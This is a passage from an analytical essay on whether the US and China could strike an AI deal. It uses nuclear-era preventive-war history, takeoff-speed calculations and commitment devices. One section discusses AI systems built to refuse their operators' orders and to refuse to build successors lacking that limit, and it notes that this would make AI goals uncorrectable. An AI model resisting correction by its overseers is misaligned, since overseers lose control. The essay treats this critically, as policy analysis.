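General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb programme, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country it did not fully trust make atomic weapons. If such a country started making them, he wrote, the United States would destroy that country's capacity to do so before it became a threat.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a conditional version of the argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later that year. He wanted the West to press the Soviet Union to join an international government with a monopoly on atomic weapons, even at the risk of war, and he expected Moscow to give in. Once the Soviet Union had a bomb, he no longer thought the threat made sense, and he later campaigned for nuclear disarmament. Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the House of Commons in January 1948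 that the best chance of avoiding war was to bring matters to a head with Moscow before it was too late.

Russell proposed combining a threat with an offer, which got the rival to sign in the earlier example of countries A and B. For this to work, Stalin would have had to believe that the United States would go to war if he refused and share control if he accepted. He had reason to doubt both. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. The monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

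Talk of striking first increased after the Soviet test. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned the speech. The Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. Truman said in a radio address that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

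### Why Truman did not attack

Truman's government had few bombs to attack with. Official figures put the stockpile at 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon found that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would neither force a surrender nor stop Soviet troops from advancing into Western Europe. The officials who wrote NSC-68, the secret strategy review of April 1950, reached much the same conclusion and added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

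It is hard to tell how much the moral objection mattered on its own, because officials who held it also thought that an attack would fail. Timing may have mattered too. In July 1949, the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one eight weeks later. A government that expects to have four more years can easily put off a decision as unpleasant as whether to attack, and the Truman administration never had to make that decision before the monopoly ended.

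### Why Washington left China's programme alone

By 1963, the United States had a huge nuclear arsenal and China had none. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show how close American officials came to using force against China. National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy told the head of the CIA in January 1963 that President Kennedy regarded a nuclear China as intolerable. Kennedy hoped that the test-ban treaty he was negotiating with Moscow would put pressure on Beijing. Officials also studied blockades, air strikes and commando raids launched from Taiwan. Bundy later called this "talk, not serious planning or real intent", but the armed forces did draw up plans for an air attack.

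American officials doubted that force could achieve much against China. General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, advised in April 1963 that overt military action was unrealistic. Even if the United States forced China to sign a test ban, nothing would guarantee that China kept to it, which is the commitment problem from the attacker's side. The air attack that the Joint Chiefs planned that December needed so many sorties that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack. Kennedy had doubted that 300 to 500 commandos could fly to a site as distant as Baotou without being shot down.

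Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, produced the most thorough analysis. In April 1964, he concluded that a successful attack would set China back perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably rebuild underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. If each period in the earlier worked example is a year, a delay of that length would justify sabotage at a tenth of the cost of war, but not war itself. Johnson's advice was similar, though more cautious. He thought covert action was the most politically feasible option and preferred to keep it in reserve in case China openly attacked a neighbour.

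American intelligence was also poor. Analysts assumed China's first bomb would use plutonium and misidentified a plant at Baotou as a plutonium reactor. They thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, although it had produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. A raid on Baotou alone would have left Lanzhou running. In August, the CIA predicted China would not test a bomb that year. China tested one on 16 October, and the Americans learned from the fallout that it used uranium.

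Johnson had also argued that a Chinese bomb would hardly change the balance of power. The United States could devastate China, while China could not reach American territory, so he expected Beijing to stay cautious. George Rathjens, an official at the US arms control agency, thought this view was complacent, because losing two or three top cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. China's behaviour in the following years supported Johnson's prediction. Burr and Richelson conclude that the CIA and State Department analysts who predicted restraint were far more accurate than Kennedy and Bundy.

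Washington wanted Soviet help before acting against China's nuclear program, partly because the Joint Chiefs thought that help could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly retreated. American officials raised the idea with Moscow in 1961, twice in 1963 and again in September 1964, but Moscow showed no interest. Khrushchev thought a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained. On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let the test happen rather than attack without provocation, while leaving open an attack if the United States and China were already fighting. He was also campaigning as the peace candidate and trying to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Burr and Richelson think his aversion to a confrontation with China was the most important reason for his decision.

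### What the comparison can support

These cases support the fear that a rising power will refuse to bind itself more than the fear that a declining power will start a preventive war. A rising power turned down an agreement that would have stopped its rise. The United States also refused to go first, so the talks do not show that only the rising power is reluctant to bind itself. A declining power that feared its rival twice considered attacking but held back.

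But neither case combined a large shift in power with an attack that was likely to work. The Soviet bomb changed the balance of power a great deal, but the United States lacked the means to prevent it. The United States could probably have delayed the Chinese bomb, which mattered less. A government that expected a rival's AI to bring a decisive advantage, and that could easily disable the rival's data centres, would have a stronger case for attacking than Truman or Johnson did. Israel did attack when it thought that the target mattered and the raid would succeed, bombing reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

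Two cases are also very few, and both involve the same country within twenty years. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the 1940s as a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and suggest learning from how leaders reasoned rather than from how things turned out. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, instead compares the AI race to the late 1950s and early 1960s, when both superpowers had nuclear weapons, and calls for a détente based on AI arms control. On his comparison, the monopoly years are a poor guide because no side has a monopoly on AI.

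Bombs also need uranium or plutonium, which come from mines and large plants. Baruch called control of raw materials the keystone of his plan. Chips and data centres are only a partial equivalent for AI, because algorithms matter too. Even the facilities that can be seen might be misjudged. American analysts had photographs of the Baotou plant and still mistook what it was for.

The most important difference between the bomb and AI is that the American lead in nuclear weapons did not compound, whereas a lead in AI might. The American monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb four years later, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating. They see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. Truman's government offered to give up, on its own terms, a monopoly that it expected to lose anyway. A government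 that expected its lead in AI to compound would have less reason to make even that offer.

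## How the size of a lead and the speed of progress change what can be agreed

The United States had nuclear weapons four years before the Soviet Union but was never able to use that lead to dictate terms. In AI, most public estimates put American models only four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. Shulman and Armstrong argued in 2011 that a lead this short could matter more than the nuclear one did, because AI can speed up its own development.

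In Shulman and Armstrong's scenario, one government gets AI that can do the work of AI researchers a few months before anyone else and uses it to make much faster progress. Its rivals trail it by only months, but they fall many technological generations behind until they have such AI too. Shulman and Armstrong don't think a lead of one generation of weapons changes much, since a state with slightly older drones can still rely on nuclear deterrence. They think a lead of many generations is much more likely to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

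They take the history of the bomb as a sign that such head starts are realistic. The first five nuclear powers ran their first tests in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, at intervals of three to eight years, even though the Soviet Union had help from spies and Britain had taken part in the American project. Speed is also a problem for diplomacy, because a treaty needs both deliberation and supervision. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, starts from the view of several earlier writers that AI could improve too fast for people to deliberate about it or supervise it.

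### What a four-month lead is worth

A "normal month" is the progress that AI makes in a month at the old pace. Country A leads country B by four months. On 1 January, A's AI takes over most of its research, and A starts making ten normal months of progress every month. B's AI does the same on 1 May. By then the gap has grown from 4 normal months to 40. B now speeds up as well, and the gap stops growing, but B still reaches every new level four months after A.

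The gap in normal months is therefore the lead multiplied by the speed-up:

| Lead | Old pace | Twice the old pace | Ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| 8 months | 8 | 16 | 80 |
| 24 months | 24 | 48 | 240 |

A four-month lead at ten times the old pace is worth more than a two-year lead at the old pace.

The calculation assumes that A speeds up overnight. If its pace instead rises steadily over a year, A is only 10 normal months ahead when B starts to speed up, and the gap takes 16 months to reach 40. B would have longer to notice and respond.

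It also assumes that B speeds up as much as A does. If B has fewer chips and manages only five times the old pace, the gap quadruples to 80 normal months by the end of the year, and B would need 16 months to get to where A is.

Finally, it assumes that there is always more progress to make. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects an explosion to slow down eventually, perhaps well short of the limits of intelligence. If progress ran out 120 normal months above the starting point, A would get there in a year and B four months later. That would end A's advantage in AI, but A might have done things in those 16 months that could not be reversed.

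Ord thinks the most neglected quantity is the generation time, the time one round of improvement takes to feed into the next. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, improving the methods for training a model takes months, and improving the software around an existing model can take seconds. If a round takes six months, a four-month lead is less than one generation. If AI cuts the round to two weeks, the same lead is almost nine generations. Ord doubts that generation times can fall close to zero, so he considers it quite plausible that growth would speed up for a while and then settle at a faster steady rate. He still lists among the dangers a wider gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

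### How large the lead is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Before then, Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points. The gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, because the strongest open models have mostly been Chinese and the strongest closed ones American.

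The four-month figure, like CAISI's, may understate how far behind the follower is. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A follower improving at that pace would need more than eight months to reach today's frontier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks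 weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags depend on the test. It was two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, five months behind on AISI's short tasks, and eight months behind on CAISI's broader tests. In AISI's simulated attack, it did worse than a model seven months older that had not been the best of its time. The three-month difference between the AISI and CAISI estimates is minor at today's pace, but at ten times that pace it would represent as much progress as 30 months do now.

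It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. AISI estimated the gap on cyber tasks at six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its measure the gap has since narrowed, while Epoch's estimate has grown by a month. AISI warns that its result does not show whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. An early test suggests they may struggle. The technology news site The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, on real flaws in the Chrome browser. It did better than any earlier open model but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

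None of these tests covers unreleased models, which Chinese companies may have as well as American ones.

### How close AI is to speeding itself up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when the loop between better AI and faster AI research would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or chips. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

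1. How much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. They estimate this at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
2. How much capability rises when algorithms improve. They estimate this at 6.5, which means that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 ECI points.
3. How much research effort rises with each extra ECI point. Almost no direct evidence exists.

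The loop therefore sustains itself if the third number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point makes research more than about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 ECI points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. The researchers think even this is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A separate survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4% per point.

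The average could also hide a recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 points, each would have added 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of them call the calibration a loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

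Other work gives a similarly wide range. In one simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. Ord thinks this is harder to achieve than such models suggest, because the generation time would have to shrink towards zero. The disagreement matters less than it seems to for a bargain between two governments. Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up with no explosion would produce a decade of progress every year, which is enough to turn a four-month lead into a forty-month one.

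Smaller speed-ups would matter too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which experts gave a 20% chance, and skilled forecasters an 8% chance, that growth in effective computing power (chips multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) would triple by 2029. At three times the old pace, a four-month lead would be as large as a one-year lead was before.

### Why a lead may not bring dominance

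The leader has to keep its lead and then turn it into power its rival can't resist. There are four main reasons to doubt that it could.

**Espionage.** If B stole A's model on 1 May, the gap would drop from 40 normal months to zero. But B would still have to run and improve the model on its own chips. If it improved the model at only half A's pace, it would be 20 normal months behind by September. B would have to keep stealing models to stay level, whereas stolen atomic bomb secrets remained useful for years.

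Followers can also learn from what leaders sell and publish. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model released in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, scores 148 on Epoch's index, close to GPT-5's 150. Epoch estimates that its developer trained it with less than a tenth of the computing power used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. DW describes this as the general approach of Chinese companies, which are barred from the best chips and have concentrated on dozens of open-source models built with "good enough" technology. Followers can also catch up by training on a leader's outputs, which is called distillation. All this depends on leaders letting outsiders use their best models. If a company kept its strongest system for its own research, where it would be most useful in a takeoff, rivals would have much less to copy.

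AI researchers need chips for experiments, and some improvements in algorithms only help if the training run is large enough. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100, and doubling *A* alone leaves it at 100, while doubling both raises it to 400. A shortage of chips could therefore stop a takeoff early. Opposition to new data centres could have a similar effect, and at least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local protests. These limits would slow the leader, but they would slow a rival with fewer chips even more, so they could make the lead last longer.

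Fast progress in AI research may also not carry over to every other field. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to speed up at first in work that computers can check automatically, such as coding and mathematics, than in messier areas. A country could be many generations ahead in writing software without being much better at building missiles.

Shulman and Armstrong think that a gap of many generations of technology could overcome nuclear deterrence, while Fearon thinks that a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence would remain out of reach. Timing also supports Fearon's view. When a country leads by four months, its rival's AI can design the same things four months later. If a missile defence takes three years to build, the rival can start working on ways around it long before it is ready. A short lead is therefore most dangerous where the leader can use an advance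 immediately, as in cyberattacks, or use it to stop the rival from catching up. A lead of several years also leaves time to build systems such as missile defences.

### Four combinations of lead and speed

The lead mostly affects which side is likely to win, and takeoff speed mostly affects how much the winner gets. If forecasts of which side will reach advanced AI first have a standard deviation of a year, a small lead of 4 months gives the leader a 63% chance of winning, and a large lead of 24 months, the most that Anthropic hopes for, gives it a 98% chance.

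Suppose that in a fast takeoff the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, as in Forethought's example. In a slow takeoff, the loser has time to copy and adapt, so suppose the winner gets 8,000 and the loser 2,000. As before, governments care about orders of magnitude, and the bargaining range is the surplus left after each side gets its minimum.

| Lead and takeoff | What each side expects | Bargaining range | Deepest plausible deal | What usually breaks it |
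|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, slow | Years of close rivalry | 1,900 units | Notice of accidents and large training runs; shared safety rules | Lack of urgency; each side hopes to pull ahead |
| Large, slow | The leader expects to stay ahead; the follower expects to weaken but survive | 160 units | Limits on the follower's AI in return for chips or access to models | The leader sees little need; the follower hopes to catch up |
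| Small, fast | Either side could win or lose everything within months | 9,600 units | A joint project or merger, signed before the speed-up | Lack of time; secret cheating |
| Large, fast | The leader expects to win outright; the follower expects to lose everything | 1,700 units | A guaranteed minimum for the follower | Nobody can enforce the guarantee; the follower turns to sabotage |

The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the range of possible agreements is widest when the lead is small and takeoff is fast, because both sides then face a serious risk of ruin and would concede a lot to avoid it. Unfortunately, a fast takeoff also leaves the least time to negotiate.

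A small lead with a slow takeoff is the case that best matches the public evidence from 2026. The leader needs at least 4,800 units, so it would barely accept an even split, and the follower needs 3,300. Neither has much reason to take the risks of a deep deal. The agreements that Washington and Beijing have made, on reporting accidents and on keeping humans involved in military decisions, are what one would expect in this case. In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a slightly more ambitious "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Neither side would have to give up its position in the race.

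**Large lead, slow takeoff.** The range of acceptable deals is narrow because there is little doubt about the outcome. The leader wants at least 7,800 units, and the follower expects about 2,000 whatever happens. But power shifts slowly enough for the two sides to adjust the terms as they go, as in the earlier example where the rising power kept the peace with a transfer in each period. Selling the follower chips or access to models in exchange for restraint would be a deal of this sort, but the leader must be willing to sell, and Washington has gone back and forth on chips.

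Anthropic expects talks to go best if the United States has a large lead. In this example, a larger lead improves the terms the leader can demand, from 4,800 units to 7,800 in a slow takeoff. But it also shrinks the range of possible agreements, from 1,900 units to 160 in a slow takeoff and from 9,600 to 1,700 in a fast one. Extending the lead is therefore counterproductive here if the aim is to get any binding deal.

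When the lead is small and takeoff is fast, each side would accept a few hundred units or less, so almost any division would suit both. But the odds can change within weeks. If A speeds up first and its chance of winning jumps from 63% to 95%, the least it would accept jumps from 330 units to 6,300. The two sides would have to merge before then. Shulman and Armstrong add that governments that are optimistic or careless about the dangers are more likely to take the lead. The government with the most to give up may therefore be the least worried about the dangers of continuing.

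Cheating also brings a larger advantage when progress is fast. If both sides promise to stay at the old pace and one secretly runs at ten times that pace for three months, it gains 27 months of normal progress on its rival. At twice the old pace, it would gain only 3. Inspectors who take three months to discover a violation might therefore be adequate in a slow takeoff but not in a fast one. Shulman and Armstrong point out that a government caught breaking a nuclear treaty can still be punished, whereas one that had secretly gone through an intelligence explosion might be able to withstand any sanctions.

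The two governments could get around the lack of time by signing a treaty now that has little effect while progress is slow but comes into force if, say, either side's generation time falls below a month. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, and mentions monthly limits on capability gains and compulsory pauses at set levels. He has companies and national regulators in mind, but a treaty could use the same measures. Either government might be tempted to ignore the trigger, but they would not have to negotiate the terms during a takeoff.

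When the lead is large and takeoff is fast, the leader would want at least 8,300 units, and the follower would settle for almost nothing because it expects to get almost nothing otherwise. A deal is easy in theory, but the commitment problem is at its worst, and the follower may prefer sabotage. Shulman and Armstrong describe an alternative in which the leader uses its advantage to enforce safety rules on everyone and then takes the next steps slowly. That could be safer than a continued race, but the follower would have no say in it.

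The calculations leave out the danger that racing ends in disaster for both sides. If racing carried a 10% risk of leaving each side with 1 unit, and an agreement removed that risk, the range in the large-lead, slow-takeoff case would grow from 160 units to 5,900. A shared danger therefore helps agreement most where the two sides otherwise have the least to bargain over. Shulman and Armstrong similarly say that states have more to gain from controlling AI than they did from controlling nuclear weapons, because a failed project could threaten everyone. But both governments have to believe in the danger and think the agreement would reduce it.

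### When neither side knows who is ahead

With so much hidden, both governments may be unsure which of them leads. Whether this helps depends on what they assume in the meantime.

If both think that the odds are even, a deal is easy to reach, as in Forethought's example.

A deal is much harder if each side has an impressive unreleased model and thinks it is ahead. In a slow takeoff, an even split fails once each side puts its own chance of winning above 66%. The threshold is 92% in a fast takeoff, because each side has more to lose and so more reason to compromise. When progress is slow, mild overconfidence is enough to prevent a division of future resources, which may be one reason nobody is negotiating one now.

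If each side fears it is behind, both would accept very poor terms, but both would also be tempted to attack. A government that thinks its rival has an 80% chance of winning everything is far above the 4% threshold at which covert sabotage became worthwhile in the earlier example. The outcome then depends largely on whether one side offers a deal before either attacks. Kreps's worry about a long period of ambiguity applies most strongly in this case.

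Governments also can't be sure how fast the takeoff will be. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because faster growth later can make up for slow growth at one stage. The loop could also be close to the threshold, where small measurement errors would change the forecast completely.

This uncertainty makes a deeper deal more attractive than it looks from the 2026 figures alone. With a small lead, the two governments would have 1,900 units to bargain over if both were sure of a slow takeoff, but about 7,000 if both thought there was a 30% chance of a fast one, because each would then be insuring itself against losing nearly everything.

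Better measurement could therefore make a deal harder to reach. To decide when limits should apply, the two governments need to know how fast AI is improving, but exchanging that information would also show which of them is ahead. If the measurements showed a clear favourite, the bargaining range would shrink, as it did when A and B waited for news. The governments would be safer agreeing on how to divide the gains before they exchange measurements.

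## Promises that could outlast a decisive advantage

Suppose countries A and B agree early to split future resources equally, and A then gains a decisive strategic advantage. In Forethought's example, A can keep its word and have 5,000 units of resources, or break it and have nearly 10,000. B is too weak to punish A, so the deal holds only if something else binds A.

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could bind itself like this, though they ask for less than an equal split. Under their strategy, which they call restraint, the United States could still build the most powerful AI and become dominant. But it would give up using a decisive advantage to threaten its rivals' survival as states, which they call "trampling" them, and it would try to make rivals believe this. They think restraint would benefit the United States, because a rival such as China would have less reason to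 start a war if it felt safe. They point out that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

### Why promises go stale

Most promises rest on a penalty for breaking them or on evidence of good intentions. A decisive advantage weakens both.

Patell and Guest call the first difficulty the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to the promise-maker once it is dominant. In Forethought's example, A backs its promise with everything it owns now, which is 10 units. If A later broke the promise, it would lose those 10 units and still have 9,990, compared with 5,000 if it kept its word. Washington's behaviour while other countries can push back is also a poor guide to its behaviour once they can't.

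The type-shift problem is that intentions change. Voters elect new leaders, and leaders change their minds, perhaps because of the power they gain. No official has ever held a decisive advantage, so a rival has no past cases to show how people behave with one. Patell and Guest think the rival may therefore assume the worst.

### Four ways to pay for credibility

Governments often try to make a promise believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost, using a model that builds on Fearon's and Powell's work. In the model, A is either restrained, with nothing to gain from trampling B, or aggressive, and B doesn't know which. A sends a signal, and B decides whether to attack. If B doesn't attack, A becomes dominant and decides whether to trample B.

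In the earlier example of a secret programme, each side expects 5 from an equal split, war reduces each side's payoff by 2, and a jump to dominance moves 4.5 from the loser to the winner.

**Tying hands.** A faces a penalty only if it breaks its word, as when a president makes a public vow and would be embarrassed to abandon it. This works if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from trampling, here 4.5. Even an aggressive government would then keep its word, so B wouldn't need to know which kind it faced. But 4.5 is nine-tenths of what A gets from the deal, and embarrassment is rarely that large a penalty. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gains from it. Foreign governments punish a liar by refusing to deal with it later, which a dominant state can tolerate. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since leading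 a prosperous world may be more attractive than ruling a resentful one, but probably not enough to make A keep its word.

**Sunk costs.** A pays a cost now, whatever it does later. Mobilising troops in a crisis is partly a sunk cost. Paying it reveals good intentions only if a restrained government would pay more than an aggressive one. Here, a restrained government would pay up to 2 to avoid a war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 6.5, because it would avoid the war and then get to trample B.

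**Installment costs** are those A pays later, also regardless of what it does, such as the cost of maintaining a nuclear base on an ally's territory. An aggressive government would pay them too, for the same reason.

**Reducible costs.** A pays up front and gets the money back if it behaves as promised. For example, building bomb shelters signals a willingness to fight, and the builder recovers some of the expense through lower losses if there is a war. Patell and Guest reverse the idea, so that A would recover a deposit by showing restraint. The deposit must be as large as the penalty would be if A tied its hands, but nobody has to be willing or able to punish A afterwards.

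In all four cases, B learns little from the signal about what A wants. Patell and Guest find one exception, in which an aggressive government would rather fight a war now than hold an advantage without using it, because it fears that B will catch up. The penalty would then have to exceed 6.5 for B to learn anything. It seems safer to look for arrangements that make bad intentions unprofitable than for arrangements that reveal good ones.

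### If a sincere government changes

Suppose B is sure that today's American government is sincere, but thinks there is a probability *p* that it will have turned aggressive by the time it is dominant. Waiting then costs B *p* times the damage from being trampled, while attacking costs B the price of a war. B holds back only if

*p* ≤ cost of war ÷ damage from being trampled.

With the numbers above, that is 44%, the same threshold as for a suspected secret programme, or about 4% for sabotage.

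If each presidential term brings a 20% chance of a government that would trample B, the chance of at least one such government is 36% after two terms and 49% after three. A perfectly sincere promise would therefore be enough to prevent war for two terms, but not sabotage for even one.

The formula assumes that a government that turns aggressive will break its promise despite the penalty. If the penalty outweighed any possible gain from dominance, even a new, aggressive government would keep the promise. But officials have to set the penalty before they know how much a later government will want to dominate.

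Regular diplomacy helps a little, even though private assurances are easy to give. It lets B see how each new government talks and what it cares about, and it lets Washington find out whether B still believes the promise.

### Taking the option away

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which change a party's incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove some of its options, as when an army burns its boats. Patell and Guest's four signals are mostly soft. Patell and Guest also consider a hard device, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. A does something now that makes trampling B impossible, or nearly so, even if A later becomes dominant and wants to do it. If B were confident that such a guarantee was in place, A's future intentions would no longer matter.

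A could try to build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, such as designing decisive weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. These abilities may emerge from general progress, so A would have to remove them deliberately. A could also build AI that has the abilities but refuses to use them, even when its operator orders it to. Developers can't yet make refusals reliable. Refusal training may restrain a company's customers, but anyone who has a model's weights can undo it with little effort, and a government that wanted to trample B would presumably have them.

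An AI that did only ordinary research could also invent the technology that made trampling possible. A guarantee that covered such inventions might rule out much useful science.

The hardest problem may be that a system that refuses to help trample B might still help build a successor that doesn't refuse. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on any successor without the same guarantee, though they expect this to be extremely difficult. If the guarantee has a 95% chance of surviving each new generation, the chance that it has failed after 12 generations is about 46%. Twelve generations take six years at six months each, but less than six months at two weeks each. A fast takeoff therefore shortens the time a promise is likely to last, as well as the time available to negotiate it.

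If this guarantee worked, it would create a new risk by deliberately making part of an AI's goals uncorrectable, when engineers need to be able to correct goals that turn out to be wrong. The same technique could also lock in mistaken or malicious principles.

### What Washington could do soon

Patell and Guest think that several near-term measures together might be enough, though no single one would be. The easiest is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their AI should behave. The United States has already accepted the principle in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Washington could then make the rule harder to drop by requiring a public process for changing it, audits of any model without it, and tight limits on who can use such a model. This could start now. But a dominant government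 could edit the document, and B could not tell from the published version whether the most secret systems followed it.

Locks built into AI chips would be harder to change. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose putting AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can check how the chip is used and, if configured to, block forbidden uses. Different parties could control the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. For a promise that must survive one side's dominance, who controls the rules matters more than the engineering. If A alone can change them, they last only as long as A wants them to. If a change needs B's consent, A can escape the rules only by breaking into its own chips or making new ones, which would take time and might give B some warning. The researchers concede that early versions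 may be less secure, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology needs several more years.

The rivals must also decide what the locks should protect. Aarne and Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader pull ahead but forbids it from threatening others, for instance by building a defence that makes their nuclear weapons useless. A balance-of-power guarantee stops the leader from getting far ahead, through caps on computing power or an obligation to share models. Leaders will prefer to promise to respect sovereignty because that restricts them less. But if B accepts that promise, it may face an unforeseen weapon years later, when it is too weak to demand new terms. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect countries that are behind to press for a balance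 of power early, while they still have military and economic leverage.

One of their options is a mutual veto, under which each side could disable much of the other's computing power by refusing to renew an operating licence. They expect the sides to use it mainly as leverage in negotiations, as a less volatile version of the standoff that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. As long as A relied on licensed chips, B could still punish A, however weak B's army was. The arrangement would also let each government damage the other's economy, and either could use that power for blackmail.

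Patell and Guest's institutional measures rely on American law and politics. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caring about sovereignty. Congress could insist on consultation before any use of force, since recent presidents have ordered air strikes in Libya, Syria and Iran without its approval. The wording would matter, because a bill introduced in 2014 covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Congress could also tighten the rules that let a president hide covert action from most of its members, and the Pentagon could stop restricting some details of AI-derived weapons to a few leading members and staff of its oversight committees.

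Such checks make a sudden change of policy harder, which helps with the type-shift problem. But new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest to B that such weapons are close. The checks also depend on Congress still being able to restrain a president who controlled the AI. Aarne and Petrie note that if a country's military is largely AI-based, whoever controls those systems controls the country. B would have to trust that American institutions could survive power becoming as concentrated within the United States as it was internationally.

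### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest describe three more speculative mechanisms. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today, and they are not sure it should.

**Escrow.** A gives a third party something valuable, which A loses if it breaks its promise to B. If A gets the deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack the next day. Computer chips may solve this, because A could house many of them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for as long as it likes. If A broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The deposit has to grow as A grows, and a dominant A might take it back by force, though it would have to attack the host and B at the same time. Data centres abroad are also exposed to other people's wars, as Amazon's were when Iran bombed them.

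**Active shields** are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler. The shields would have to make up most of A's arsenal, and B would need to know that A was not building ordinary weapons elsewhere. They would also have to be hard to deceive, because A could fake an attack on itself to unlock them and B could hide a real attack to keep them locked. A weapon that won't work inside B's borders is simpler, because it only has to detect its location and doesn't have to work out who started the war. Nuclear weapons already carry locks against unauthorised use, which shows that governments will restrict their own arsenals, although those locks are there to stop rogue officers and a shield would have to stop the government that built it.

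**Automatic degradation.** If sensors detected an American first strike, key American assets would lock or destroy themselves. A simple version is a switch that cuts the power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked similarly. Once a participant notified the UN Security Council of a serious violation, sanctions returned unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. An override would let a dominant A cancel the penalty, but without one a false alarm would be disastrous. If the penalty is 4.5 and there is a 1% chance of a false alarm in each period, A loses an average of 0.045 per period, about a tenth of its income from an equal split. B would also have a reason to fake evidence of a first strike.

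A determined government could escape any of the three by building new AI or weapons outside the scheme. How long each would bind A depends on how long that takes and whether B can detect it.

### Arrangements that bind both sides

Patell and Guest concentrate on promises that one country can make alone. Forethought considers how two powers could enforce a division of resources together.

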